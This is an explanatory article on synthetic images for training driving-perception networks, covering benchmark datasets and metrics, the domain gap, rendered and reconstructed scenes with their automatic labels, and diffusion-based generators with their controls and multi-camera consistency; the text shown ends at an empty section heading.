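# Synthetic images for training driving perception: graphics engines, generative models and transfer to real roads

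## What are synthetic training images for?

Synthetic training images are pictures made wholly or partly by a computer program and used to train a neural network. In driving research, the network usually has to find roads, vehicles and people in the view from a car's camera. Some images come from graphics engines like those behind video games, some come from generative models trained on photographs, and some are photographs to which a program has added rain or fog. The practice is older than today's generative models. In *Synthetic Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Song, He and colleagues (2023) trace the first public synthetic dataset for driving to 2010. It contained 90 pictures of 18 urban road scenes and was made for research on fog.

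### What a perception network takes in and puts out

A perception network is a neural network that finds objects or road surfaces in sensor data. Here the data is a camera image, represented as three numbers per pixel. In semantic segmentation, the network assigns a class such as road, sidewalk or rider to every pixel. In object detection, it draws a box around each object and names the object's class. A 3D detector also gives each box's position in metres, size and heading, which the car's planning software needs to keep the car a safe distance from the object.

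A label is the correct answer attached to a training image, such as a class for each pixel or a set of boxes. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the label, computes an error, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over thousands of images. Even a good image is much less useful for this procedure without a label.

Researchers test their methods on a few public datasets. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard dataset for segmentation. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard one for 3D detection with cameras all around the car. *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) provided images of bad weather, which Cityscapes lacks. KITTI, from 2012, is the oldest of the four.

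| Dataset | Where | Images and labels | Weather and light |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | About 15,000 images, 200,000 3D boxes | No night, no rain |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly German | 5,000 images with fine pixel labels, 20,000 with coarse ones | No night, no heavy rain or snow |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from six cameras, 1.4 million 3D boxes | 19.4% rain, 11.6% night |
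| ACDC | Switzerland | 4,006 images with pixel labels in the Cityscapes classes | Fog, night, rain and snow, about 1,000 images each |

### Why labelled photographs of bad weather are scarce

A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it should work safely, including road types, light and weather. Some of these conditions, such as heavy rain or lens flare at night, can cause errors. Developers need labelled images of them, but ordinary driving yields few. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) describes how common scenes recur many times in recordings while rare and dangerous ones appear only occasionally. A company that wants images of fog may have to send its cars to a foggy region, and *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (Hammam, Krishnaswami Sreedhar and colleagues,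 2024) gives this cost as one reason to look for substitutes.

BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, has far too few foggy images to train on. Sakaridis and colleagues checked its 10,000 images with pixel labels by hand and found 1,346 that showed fog, night, rain or snow. Only 23 were foggy and 213 rainy, and the labels on such images contained serious errors. *A-BDD* (Assion, Gressner and colleagues, 2024) reports even fewer, with under 20 foggy images and under 100 rainy ones. The counts may differ because the two teams searched different parts of the dataset or defined rain differently.

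People then have to label the images the cars record. Each of the 5,000 finely labelled Cityscapes images took more than an hour and a half, including quality control, for a total of at least 7,500 hours. Bad weather roughly doubles the time. Labelling ACDC took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,000 hours in all, because people often cannot make out objects in fog or darkness. To help with this, Sakaridis and colleagues drove every route a second time in clear weather. Annotators first labelled what they were sure of in the bad-weather image, then used the clear image of the same place and the surrounding video to fill in or correct the rest. Song and colleagues cite an average cost of $0.86 per outlined segment and 15 to 30 segments in a typical image, or roughly $13 to $26 per image.

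A graphics engine avoids most of this expense because it can output the labels along with the image. Song and colleagues add that the first synthetic image may well cost more than a photograph, because somebody has to build the scene, and that the savings come from generating many images.

### How researchers score a network

For segmentation the usual score is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, count the pixels the network got right (true positives, TP), the pixels it wrongly gave to the class (false positives, FP) and the pixels of the class it missed (false negatives, FN). Then

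IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN).

Suppose a car covers 1,000 pixels. The network labels 900 pixels as car, of which 800 are on the car and 100 are on the road beside it. It misses the car's other 200 pixels, so the IoU is 800 / (800 + 100 + 200), or about 0.73. Missed pixels and wrongly labeled pixels both lower the IoU, so a network cannot improve its score by labeling everything as car.

Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average IoU over all classes, 19 of them in Cityscapes and ACDC, and papers usually give it as a percentage. The average can hide large differences between classes. HRNet, a strong segmentation network of its time, reached an mIoU of 75.0 after training on ACDC's own labels, with 95.3 for road and 54.0 for riders. Cordts and colleagues also pointed out a bias toward large objects. Pixels are counted over the whole test set, so one large nearby car counts as much as many small distant ones.

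Detection needs a different score, because a detector attaches a confidence to each box it reports. If only the most confident boxes count, nearly all will be right, but many objects will be missing. Including less confident boxes captures more objects but adds false alarms. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over the classes.

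Datasets differ in how they decide whether a detected box is correct. KITTI requires it to overlap the true box, with an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues instead require the centres of the two boxes to be close together on the ground, and they average the result over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. They chose this because a pedestrian or bicycle takes up so little ground that a small position error leaves no overlap, which makes it hard to rank camera-only detectors. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) still follows the nuScenes protocol.

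The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds a measure of how good the matched boxes are:

NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − min(1, error)) over five errors].

The five are errors in position, size, heading, speed and attribute (whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing, for example). These errors separated two detectors in the original nuScenes tests that had almost the same mAP. MonoDIS, which used only camera images, had an mAP of 30.4% and an NDS of 38.4%, while PointPillars, which used laser scans, had 30.5% and 45.3%. MonoDIS misjudged speeds by 1.55 metres per second on average, so it earned nothing for speed, while PointPillars was off by 0.32. MonoDIS also located objects less accurately.

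### The domain gap

The domain gap is the difference between the images a network was trained on and the images it processes in use. This difference reduces the network's accuracy. *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) relates the error on real images to the error on the synthetic training images, an appearance gap and a content gap.

The appearance gap is a difference in texture, colour, lighting or reflectance. It also occurs between real photographs taken in different conditions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, note that a sidewalk wet with rain looks much like a road, and that snow makes sidewalk and open ground hard to separate. A network that learned to recognise sidewalks in dry weather will confuse them with roads or open ground in these conditions.

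The content gap concerns which things occur, where and how often. Cityscapes has on average 7.0 people in each finely labelled image, while KITTI has 0.8. A network trained on KITTI's quiet suburban streets gets few examples of crowded crossings, and sharper photographs of the same streets would not help. *Scalable Modular Synthetic Data Generation for Advancing Aerial Autonomy* (2022), a paper on drones, notes that researchers have put far more work into the appearance gap, the easier of the two. One difficulty with the content gap is that computing it exactly requires labels from the real domain, and people use synthetic images because they lack those labels.

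Generative models also produce pictures whose structure is wrong, such as people without faces. *Improving the Effectiveness of Deep Generative Data* (2023) lists this as a separate "quality gap".

ACDC gives a rough estimate of the current gap for weather and darkness. The table shows mIoU for two networks that had labels only from Cityscapes and one trained on ACDC's labels.

| Network | Labels from | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
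|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ (2021 test) | Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| HRNet (2021 test) | ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
| SIFR (2026) | Cityscapes | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 |

The last row comes from *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (Bai, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026). Their network builds on CLIP and DINOv2, two large image models pretrained on huge general collections of pictures. Without training on any labelled bad-weather driving images, it beats the 2021 HRNet in fog and comes close in snow and rain, but it is still well behind at night. The three networks differ in size and pretraining, so a difference of a point or two means little. But the change since 2021 is large, and synthetic rain that helped a 2021 network may add little to one that already copes with rain.

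Real labels helped the older networks greatly. Sakaridis and colleagues trained one architecture on Cityscapes, and it scored 38.0 on all of ACDC. The same architecture with just 100 labelled ACDC images scored 47.1, higher than all eight methods they tried for adapting a network with unlabelled ACDC images. Adaptation has since improved, and Li and colleagues report 75.7 without ACDC labels, though they suspect their method is weaker in severe darkness.

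### Four kinds of image

Four kinds of image can stand in for a plain labelled photograph.

A graphics engine computes a rendered image from a 3D description of a scene. The engine already has the class and position of every object, so it can also produce the image's labels.

A generated image is made by a generative model trained on real images. The model needs a conditioning input that specifies what to depict, which can be text, a set of boxes, a map, or an image giving the depth or class of each pixel. Most such models are now diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step. The image is not rendered from a 3D scene, so its label is accurate only to the extent that the image matches the conditioning input.

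A repainted image is a rendered image that a generative model has changed to look more like a photograph. The model should leave the layout alone so that the engine's label still fits. Repainting therefore addresses only the appearance gap. However, Keser, Savkin and Tombari (2021) observe in *Content Disentanglement for Semantically Consistent Synthetic-to-Real Domain Adaptation* that such methods produce attractive pictures but usually alter some of the content as well.

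An edited photograph, which many papers call an augmented image, is a real photograph that a program has altered. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, mentions Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes, which are Cityscapes photographs with fog or rain added. Assion and colleagues made 63,700 images from 1,820 fair-weather BDD100K photographs, producing 35 versions of each with fog, puddles, sun glare and other effects at five strengths. The original labels still applied because most of the effects hardly hide or change the objects. Assion and colleagues describe edited photographs as a third type of data between real and fully synthetic. Song and colleagues, however, count Foggy Cityscapes as a synthetic dataset.

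Opinions differ on how well rendered and generated images cover rare events. Song and colleagues see this coverage as a main advantage, since a developer can compose a dangerous scene on demand. Reis and colleagues rate both kinds of image "poor" at covering rare events and real recordings "limited", which is slightly better. These ratings are qualitative judgements, not measurements. The two views may conflict less than they seem to, because an engine can repeat a rare event that somebody has thought of, but a camera on the road can also record events that nobody anticipated.

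### Three doubts from 2024

Hammam and colleagues, at the company neurocat, chose edited photographs to strengthen networks in difficult parts of the ODD. They first considered graphics engines and generative models, but they thought it was unclear whether the images were completely photorealistic and whether a network "will train on them". With generative models, it could also be hard to control details such as the size of the raindrops or the reflectivity of a wet street. They argued that the original photograph is already realistic, so only the alteration has to look right.

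These were one team's reasons for choosing a method. The team ran no experiments on fully synthetic images, so its doubts remain open questions. The first two apply to both rendered and generated images, and the third applies only to generated ones. Some of the doubts could be right and others wrong, since a picture that no person would take for a photograph might still teach a network what a truck looks like. Editing also has a limit. Adding rain to a fair-weather photograph leaves the rest of the scene unchanged, so if people walk, dress or drive differently in the rain, the edited image will not show it.

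## How does a graphics engine make an image and its labels?

A graphics engine renders an image from a 3D description that lists every object with its position and materials, along with the lights and a virtual camera. To colour a pixel, the engine has to work out which surface the camera sees there. It can save that result in a second file, which serves as the label.

### Building the scene

The objects come from a library of ready-made 3D models, called assets. Each asset has a mesh (a surface built from small triangles), textures (pictures stretched over the mesh) and material settings that determine how the surface reflects light. Liu and David (2026) note in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* that public collections and online shops now offer many good assets, which makes simulators easier to build.

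A program can generate some objects from rules instead of taking them from a library of models. *Procedural Modeling and Physically Based Rendering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Tsirikoglou, Kronander and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that generates new buildings, roads and traffic lights for every image from parameters such as road width, curb height and window size. For cars, people and traffic signs, the researchers used a small set of finished models and varied their position, heading and some surface properties.

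Next, artists or scripts place the objects in the scene. Artists laid out the first two towns of CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, by hand, with 2.9 and 1.4 kilometres of road. For the UrbanSyn dataset, described in *All for One, and One for All*, Gómez, Silva and colleagues (2023) traced roads and sidewalks from real OpenStreetMap maps. A script then added buildings, trees and street furniture, and checked that objects did not overlap.

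Traffic in *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) follows simple rules. Cars keep to their lane, obey traffic lights and speed limits, and choose a direction at intersections. Pedestrians wander about town, guided by a map that favors sidewalks and marked crossings. If a car hits a pedestrian, the simulator deletes the pedestrian and puts a new one somewhere else.

Light and weather are numbers in the same description. Sun, Segu and colleagues (2022) made the *SHIFT* dataset in CARLA. They set the time of day by the height of the sun, from directly overhead to 5 degrees below the horizon, put 50, 100 or 250 vehicles on a map, and set cloud, rain and fog separately. The last entry in the description is the camera, with its position on the car, direction, field of view and resolution.

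In CARLA, a developer sends these settings from a Python script to a server, which runs the physics and renders the images. *CARJAN* (2025), which builds on CARLA 0.9.15 and Unreal Engine 4, reports that such scripts require a lot of code and that a small mistake can stop the simulator without a clear error message. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used the same version of CARLA with six of its ready-made towns.

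### Rasterisation and path tracing

Game engines mostly use rasterisation. The engine projects each triangle onto the image, finds the pixels it covers and keeps the nearest triangle at each pixel. It then computes a colour from the material and the lights. This is fast because the engine can treat each surface largely on its own. Light that has bounced off other surfaces is harder to compute, so the engine approximates it, often with values computed in advance. Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, rendered their Virtual KITTI dataset and its labels this way at 5 to 8 frames per second on one desktop computer.

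Path tracing, the method behind film effects, simulates the light itself. It rests on the rendering equation, which gives the light that leaves a point x on a surface in the direction ω_o:

L_out(x, ω_o) = L_emit(x, ω_o) + ∫ L_in(x, ω_i) · ρ(x, ω_i, ω_o) · cos θ_i dω_i.

L_emit is light that the surface gives off, as a headlamp does. The integral adds up the light L_in that arrives from every direction ω_i above the surface. ρ describes how strongly the material reflects light from ω_i towards ω_o. θ_i is the angle between ω_i and the perpendicular to the surface, and its cosine accounts for slanting light, which spreads over a larger area.

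The equation is hard to solve because the light arriving at one point comes from other points, so the light leaving each surface depends on the light leaving all the others. Exact solutions exist only for trivial scenes, so a path tracer estimates the integral. It sends random paths from the camera through each pixel, follows them as they bounce between surfaces, and averages the light they collect.

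Too few paths leave the image grainy, and halving the grain takes about four times as many paths. Gómez and colleagues began with 128 paths per pixel, let the renderer add more in the grainiest areas, up to 256, and cleaned up the remaining grain with a neural network. That cut the time per image from potentially several hours to around a hundred seconds. Haze takes longer to render because light also scatters in the air between surfaces. On two graphics cards, their roundabout scenes took an average of 37 seconds per image without haze and 121 seconds with it.

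### Lens and sensor

A real camera adds faults to an image, and a graphics engine can simulate them. In *Synscapes*, Wrenninge and Unger (2018) blurred the dataset's images with a formula for how a lens scatters a point of light, and added noise from the electronics that read out the sensor. V7 Labs' *A photorealistic synthetic dataset for street scene parsing* lists further steps. The simulated sensor records 10 bits per value and has shot noise, the random variation in how many photons reach a pixel. Exposure is automatic and can go wrong in high-contrast scenes, as it does in real cameras. A response curve and rounding to 8 bits then produce the final file.

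A path tracer can produce motion blur without a separate filter by spreading its paths over the time the shutter is open, with the car and other objects in slightly different positions for each path.

### Why the labels come with the image

Many game engines render an image in two stages, a technique called deferred shading, which *Playing for Data* (Richter, Vineet and colleagues, 2016) explains. The engine first processes the geometry and fills several images of the same size as the final picture. One holds the depth at each pixel, another the direction the surface faces, and others how the surface reflects light. Together these images form the G-buffer, which contains the depth label before the final picture exists. The engine then computes the lighting from the G-buffer without returning to the geometry.

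Engines usually need another pass to record which object each pixel belongs to. Gaidon and colleagues rendered each frame four times, for the picture, the depth, the objects and the motion of each pixel since the previous frame. In the object pass, they gave each object of interest its own flat colour, unaffected by light and shadow, so two identical red cars can be told apart even in deep shadow.

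The picture and the labels come from the same geometry and the same camera, so they match pixel for pixel. Any later step that moves pixels breaks the match unless the program applies it to the labels too. For this reason, Richter and colleagues left out the lens distortion that the game they used added at the end.

People still decide what the labels mean. The first version of CARLA had 12 classes, including lane markings. Synscapes gives a cyclist and the bicycle different classes in the pixel labels but lists them as one object, to match Cityscapes and other datasets.

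Rendered datasets are also made in a different order from real ones. With real recordings, a team drives first, then selects scenes and labels them. *Synthetic Datasets as a Key to Automated Driving Functions*, a 2026 article from IPG Automotive, which makes the simulator CarMaker, describes choosing the scenarios first, then the labels, and then running the simulation. If a trained network performs poorly on construction sites, the team can generate images of construction sites.

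### One pedestrian, from description to label

Suppose the scene description contains a woman 1.75 metres tall and 0.6 metres wide, 20 metres ahead of the camera and 3 metres to the right. She is object number 300 and belongs to the class "person". To make her 3D label, the engine only has to copy her position, size and heading from the scene description.

For the box in the image, the engine projects her outline. Take the Synscapes camera, which has a focal length of about 1,591 pixels and an image centre at column 771 and row 361, and suppose it is level and 1.22 metres above the road. A point X metres to the right, Y metres below the camera and Z metres ahead lands at

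column = 771 + 1,591 × X / Z, row = 361 + 1,591 × Y / Z.

Her feet are 1.22 metres below the camera and land in row 458. The top of her head is 0.53 metres above it and lands in row 319. Her sides fall in columns 986 and 1,034. Ignoring her thickness, these two rows and two columns are the edges of the box.

The pixel mask comes from the object pass. Synscapes encodes each object's number in the colour of its pixels, as red + 256 × green + 256² × blue. If a woman in the scene is object 300, her pixels have red 44, green 1 and blue 0. The program collects all pixels of that colour, say 3,000, to get her exact outline.

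If a parked car hides her legs, the mask shrinks to perhaps 1,800 pixels. The box stays the same because the engine computes it from her whole body, whereas a human annotator would have to guess where her feet are. Gaidon and colleagues divide the mask's area by the box's area to estimate how much of an object is visible. In this example, the ratio drops from 45% to 27%.

### What the engine controls and what it gets wrong

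A developer controls everything in the description exactly, and so can repeat a scene and change one thing. Virtual KITTI contains the same drives in fog, in rain, at sunset and with the camera turned 15 degrees to the side. In Synscapes, each scene parameter varies independently, so a researcher can compare a low sun with a high one without also comparing busy streets with empty ones.

The image can only show what is in the description. In 2017 CARLA had 40 buildings, 16 vehicle models and 50 pedestrian models. UrbanSyn's roundabout scenes use five cars, five trucks and one bus. Tsirikoglou and colleagues argue that a few models still give a rich dataset because each appears at many distances and angles. That varies the viewpoint but doesn't add new types of vehicle. They also note that the more images someone takes in a fixed town, the more alike the images become.

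Rendered surfaces tend to be too clean. Gómez and colleagues criticise Synscapes for simplified roads and buildings that lack the flaws of real ones, and they gave each of their own 155 traffic signs three levels of noise. They were promoting a rival dataset, but another of their complaints is easy to check by counting. About 70% of Synscapes images contain a train, far more often than a driver sees one in a city. This content gap is deliberate and gives the network enough examples of a rare class.

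Liu and David write that artificial noise rarely captures the full complexity of real operation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) find in *DriveCtrl* that simulator video still differs substantially from real driving in its motion as well as its appearance.

The labels can also be too complete. An engine will label a person even when only an elbow shows, or a car completely hidden by fog, and training then penalises the network for missing something nobody could see. In SHIFT, 41.2% of the boxes are smaller than 15 pixels (measured as the square root of width times height), compared with 30.9% in BDD100K, whose images are nearly the same size. Some of these small objects are visible and useful. For Virtual KITTI, Gaidon and colleagues set limits on how much of a labelled car could be hidden or cut off, chosen to match the human labels in KITTI. In fog, they computed each car's visibility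 from the formula used to render the fog.

### The main rendered datasets

| Name | Year | Renderer | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual KITTI | 2016 | Unity game engine | About 17,000 frames |
| SYNTHIA | 2016 | Unity game engine | 13,400 separate images and about 200,000 video frames |
| Playing for Data | 2016 | The game Grand Theft Auto V | About 25,000 images |
| CARLA | 2017 | Unreal Engine 4 | A simulator, so no fixed number |
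| Synscapes | 2018 | Path tracer | 25,000 images |
| SHIFT | 2022 | CARLA | 2.5 million frames |
| UrbanSyn | 2023 | Path tracer | 7,539 images |

Gaidon and colleagues copied real streets from five KITTI drives. They placed virtual cars where the KITTI labels located the real ones and added trees and buildings by hand. Each world took about one person-day to build. In *The SYNTHIA Dataset*, Ros, Sellart and colleagues (2016) built an imaginary city from reusable blocks and rendered it in all four seasons. For the separate images, they kept camera positions at least 10 metres apart and varied the traffic, light and road textures at each one.

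Richter and colleagues used a world that a game studio had already built, but they had no access to its code or object names. They placed a program between the game and the graphics card to record which mesh, texture and shader (a small program that computes a surface's colour) produced each pixel. Pixels with the same combination formed a patch, which nearly always belonged to one type of object. A person clicked on a patch and named its class, and the software gave the same class to matching patches in every other image. Labelling the whole set still took 49 hours, or about 7 seconds per image, but the team estimated that the usual method would have taken at least 12 person-years.

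Dosovitskiy and colleagues built CARLA partly because commercial games give researchers little control over weather, traffic or cameras. Using games is also legally questionable, according to Wrenninge and Unger, although the publisher of Grand Theft Auto V allowed non-commercial use of footage under certain conditions. CARLA's models are free to use.

Wrenninge and Unger's program builds a new scene for each Synscapes image instead of using a virtual town. It is based on an earlier system by Tsirikoglou and colleagues, which saves work by modelling only what the camera can see directly or through reflections and shadows. For SHIFT, Sun and colleagues used CARLA's towns and let conditions change during a drive, for example from day to night. UrbanSyn is deliberately small because its makers avoided similar views under similar light.

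### Scenes reconstructed from recorded drives

A developer can also build a scene from a recording instead of modelling it. The inputs are the photographs, the camera's position and direction for each one, boxes that follow the moving vehicles and, often, laser scans. A program renders a rough first scene from one of the recorded camera positions, compares the result with the photograph taken there and adjusts the scene to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times for all the photographs.

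The two dominant ways to store such a scene are neural radiance fields and 3D Gaussian splatting. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey last updated in October 2026, treats both as fundamentals of the field. A neural radiance field is a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To render a pixel, the program queries the network at many points along the line of sight. Gaussian splatting stores the scene as a cloud of soft, translucent ellipsoids, often millions, each with a position, shape, opacity and colour. The program projects them onto the image and blends them from front to back. This is usually much faster because the program doesn't have to run a network at every point along every line of sight.

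Both methods blend colours with the same sum:

C = Σ c_i · α_i · (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2) … (1 − α_{i−1}).

Here c_i is the colour of the i-th point or ellipsoid from the front and α_i is its opacity. The remaining factors give the share of light that passes through everything in front of it. If the first ellipsoid has an opacity of 0.1 and the second 0.8, they contribute 10% and 72% of their colours, which leaves 18% for whatever is behind them.

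The virtual camera can move freely in such a scene. Vehicles can move too if the program has fitted each one as a separate object inside its box. A developer can then delete a car or copy it into another lane. People are harder to model because their bodies change shape as they walk.

Lighting is a problem in both cases. The stored colours normally include the sun and shadows from the day of the recording, so a car moved into the shade stays bright and its old shadow remains on the road. Some reconstructions model light separately, but Liu and David note that they often assume fixed base materials and only approximate the geometry, which makes the result less realistic.

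The labels are also less exact than a graphics engine's. Depth comes from the reconstruction and bounding boxes from the recording. For pixel classes, a person or another network must first label the original images, and any mistakes carry over to the new labels.

Image quality is best on the recorded path and falls with distance from it, because the program has photographs to check against only along that path. For example, the program might place a sign 12 metres straight ahead of the car when it is really 10 metres away. As the car drives towards the sign, it stays in the middle of the image whatever its distance, so the photographs do little to expose the error. If the virtual camera then moves 3 metres to the side, the sign appears about 80 pixels out of place with the camera from the pedestrian example. Laser scans reduce such errors where they reach, but the program leaves a hole or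 a smear where no sensor recorded the surface, such as on the curb side of a parked car. Small shifts within a lane therefore tend to look much better than a change of lane.

Building a scene does not require a recorded drive. Zhao and colleagues mention MagicDrive3D, which combines generated video from several viewpoints with Gaussian splatting. The scene's geometry depends on how well the generated views agree with one another.

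## How does a generative model make an image, and how is it labelled?

A generative model learns from real images what streets look like and then makes new ones, so nobody has to model a car or a wet road in 3D. For years most such models were generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network makes images and a second learns to tell them from photographs, while the first learns to make images that the second mistakes for photographs. Diffusion models have since become dominant, as Noguchi notes in *AtteConDA* (2026).

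### Adding noise and learning to predict it

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, worked out the recipe that later image generators build on. Training begins by spoiling photographs. A program takes a photograph x_0, with its pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and mixes in random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

The noise is a separate random number for every pixel value, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The step t runs from 1 to 1,000 and sets how much of the photograph remains. ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β_i) over all steps up to t, where β_i is the small amount of noise added at step i. Ho and colleagues increased β_i evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. With these values, the photograph's pixel values shrink to 72% of their original size by step 250, to 28% by step 500 and to less than 1% by step 1,000, when only noise is visible.

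A neural network ε_θ receives the noisy picture and the step number and predicts the noise. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the squared error

L = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

over many photographs, steps and random draws. Nobody has to label anything for this, because the program added the noise itself and so has the right answer.

Removing all the noise in one jump works badly because a small error in the predicted noise becomes a large error in the pixel. For example, if a pixel has value 0.5 and a noise value of 1, the noisy pixel at step 500 is 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 1 = 1.10. A network that predicts the noise as exactly 1 recovers 0.5, but a prediction of 0.9 gives (1.10 − 0.96 × 0.9) / 0.28, or about 0.84.

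To make a new image, the sampler therefore starts from pure noise and works backwards from step 1,000 in small steps:

x_{t−1} = (1 / √α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t · z.

Here α_t is 1 − β_t, z is fresh noise and σ_t sets its standard deviation. At step 500 the sampler subtracts only about 1% of the predicted noise, then adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The network makes a new prediction at every step, so later steps can correct earlier errors. Broad shapes appear before details, and starting from different noise produces a different street.

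A thousand passes through a large network take a long time, but newer models need far fewer. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models from the chip maker NVIDIA that use a variant in which the network predicts the direction from the noise towards the image. NVIDIA has since trained a driving version that needs four steps.

### Working on a compressed image

Most image generators also work on a compressed form of the image instead of its pixels. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) summarise the usual design, the latent diffusion model, in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*. An encoder network turns the image x into a much smaller array of numbers z, called the latent. The program adds and removes noise in z, and a decoder network turns the cleaned latent back into an image.

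NVIDIA's driving models, described in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), compress each block of 16 × 16 pixels over four video frames into 48 numbers. With three colour values per pixel, the original block contains 16 × 16 × 4 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so the latent is 64 times smaller.

This may degrade small objects. With the camera from the earlier pedestrian example, the same woman at 100 metres would be about 28 pixels high and 10 wide, narrower than one block. The decoder has to restore her outline from a few numbers that also describe the road behind her.

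### Guidance strength

A model trained only as above makes streets at random. To steer it, researchers also give the network a conditioning input c, such as a caption, during training and sampling. The network may still follow c only loosely, so most samplers exaggerate its effect. The standard method comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the program withholds c from a random share of the examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. During sampling, the program runs the network both ways and combines the results:

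ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, c) − w · ε_θ(x_t).

Suppose the predicted noise for one pixel is 0.5 with the caption "rainy street" and 0.3 without it. With w = 0, the sampler uses 0.5. With w = 2, it uses 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.9, which strengthens the caption's effect on the pixel.

Stronger guidance makes samples match the conditioning input better but also makes them more alike. Ho and Salimans measured this trade-off, and *Generative Models* (2026) describes it too. Training images made with weak guidance don't match their labels, but with strong guidance, a model asked for rainy streets produces many versions of the most typical one.

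### Text, boxes, maps and depth

Driving world models generate driving video from a scene layout, actions or text. Text works well for describing a scene's appearance but is awkward for specifying where twenty cars should go. NVIDIA's driving models therefore use captions to describe the weather, light, road surface, region and details such as the colour of a van. A second input, which NVIDIA calls a World Scenario Map, specifies the layout.

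The scenario map is a simple drawing of the scene as each camera would see it. A program takes the 3D box of every vehicle and person, projects it into the image using the camera's lens model, and draws it in a colour that indicates its class. Shading on the box shows which way the object faces. The program also projects lane lines, road edges, crosswalks, traffic signs and lights from a detailed road map. The graphics engine used the same projection to produce the pedestrian's box, but here the projection is done before the image is generated.

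Many earlier driving models instead take a road map seen from above. Such a map is convenient for describing traffic, but the network has to learn where each part of it appears in each camera's image. Zeng and colleagues call both maps and boxes "sparse" controls because they leave many details unspecified. A box gives a car's size and heading but not its shape, and it doesn't show how a pedestrian holds her arms.

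Dense controls give a value for every pixel. Zeng and colleagues start from a real video and estimate the depth, surface direction and edges of the background. They then place a 3D model, such as a truck, in the scene and render its picture and mask for every camera. Their generator combines all five inputs into a finished video. The result follows the intended shapes closely, but dense controls are much harder to invent from scratch than sparse ones because they must be computed from an existing video or 3D scene.

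Image-like controls often enter through a ControlNet, a trainable branch attached to a large generator whose own weights stay frozen. The branch reads the depth or edge image, and its outputs are added to those of the generator's layers. The connections start at zero, so training begins with the generator's behaviour unchanged and the branch gradually learns to steer it. The generator keeps what it learned from a huge collection of images, and the branch needs far fewer examples. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) lists NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer2.5 models, which use this kind of branch. They accept edges, blurred video, class images or depth, and in the driving version a scenario map. Cosmos 3 has no separate control branch. It encodes the control video the same way as the target video and processes both together, with noise only on the target.

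Controls can also conflict when several are used together. Noguchi gives the example of a depth image, which fixes broad shapes and distances, and an edge image, which fixes fine contours. The two can be inconsistent around trees, poles and the borders of signs, distorting the generated image. Noguchi's model selects one control for each small patch of the image instead of adding them all up.

### Several cameras and successive frames

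When a car has seven cameras, the same van appears in two or three of them. If a generative model makes the van white in one view and grey in the next, or changes it between frames, the images can't be used to train a network that combines cameras or measures speed.

Generators handle this mainly through attention, an operation in which each patch of the latent collects information from other patches and weights it by relevance. In *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI*, a patch can draw on every patch of its own camera's clip, but only on the preceding 0.4 seconds from other cameras. For 11 cameras and 397 frames, NVIDIA calculates that a simplified form of this scheme needs about a tenth of the computation required to let every patch draw on every other.

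The conditioning input also helps keep the views consistent. All scenario maps come from one 3D scene, so the van's boxes agree across cameras. NVIDIA's captioning model processes all views together before captioning each one, so the captions agree on the weather and the van's colour. The generator also learns a fixed set of numbers for each camera position. NVIDIA found that this worked well for its own camera arrangement, which never changed during training. The generator would probably need further training for a car with different cameras.

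The offline model removes noise from a whole clip of up to 13 seconds at once, so later frames can influence earlier ones. The streaming model makes 12 frames at a time and uses only what came before, which lets a user change the scene while the video runs. Each piece continues from generated frames, so errors could build up, and NVIDIA therefore also trained the model on its own output. In two continuous one-hour runs, the scores for quality and consistency showed no lasting decline, although the appearance of objects could still deteriorate.

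The views generated for different cameras now agree well. Human raters scored the offline model between 2.93 and 2.98 out of 3 on this agreement, depending on the type of object. An earlier NVIDIA system generated one camera's view first and then expanded it to the others.

### Generators in use in late 2026

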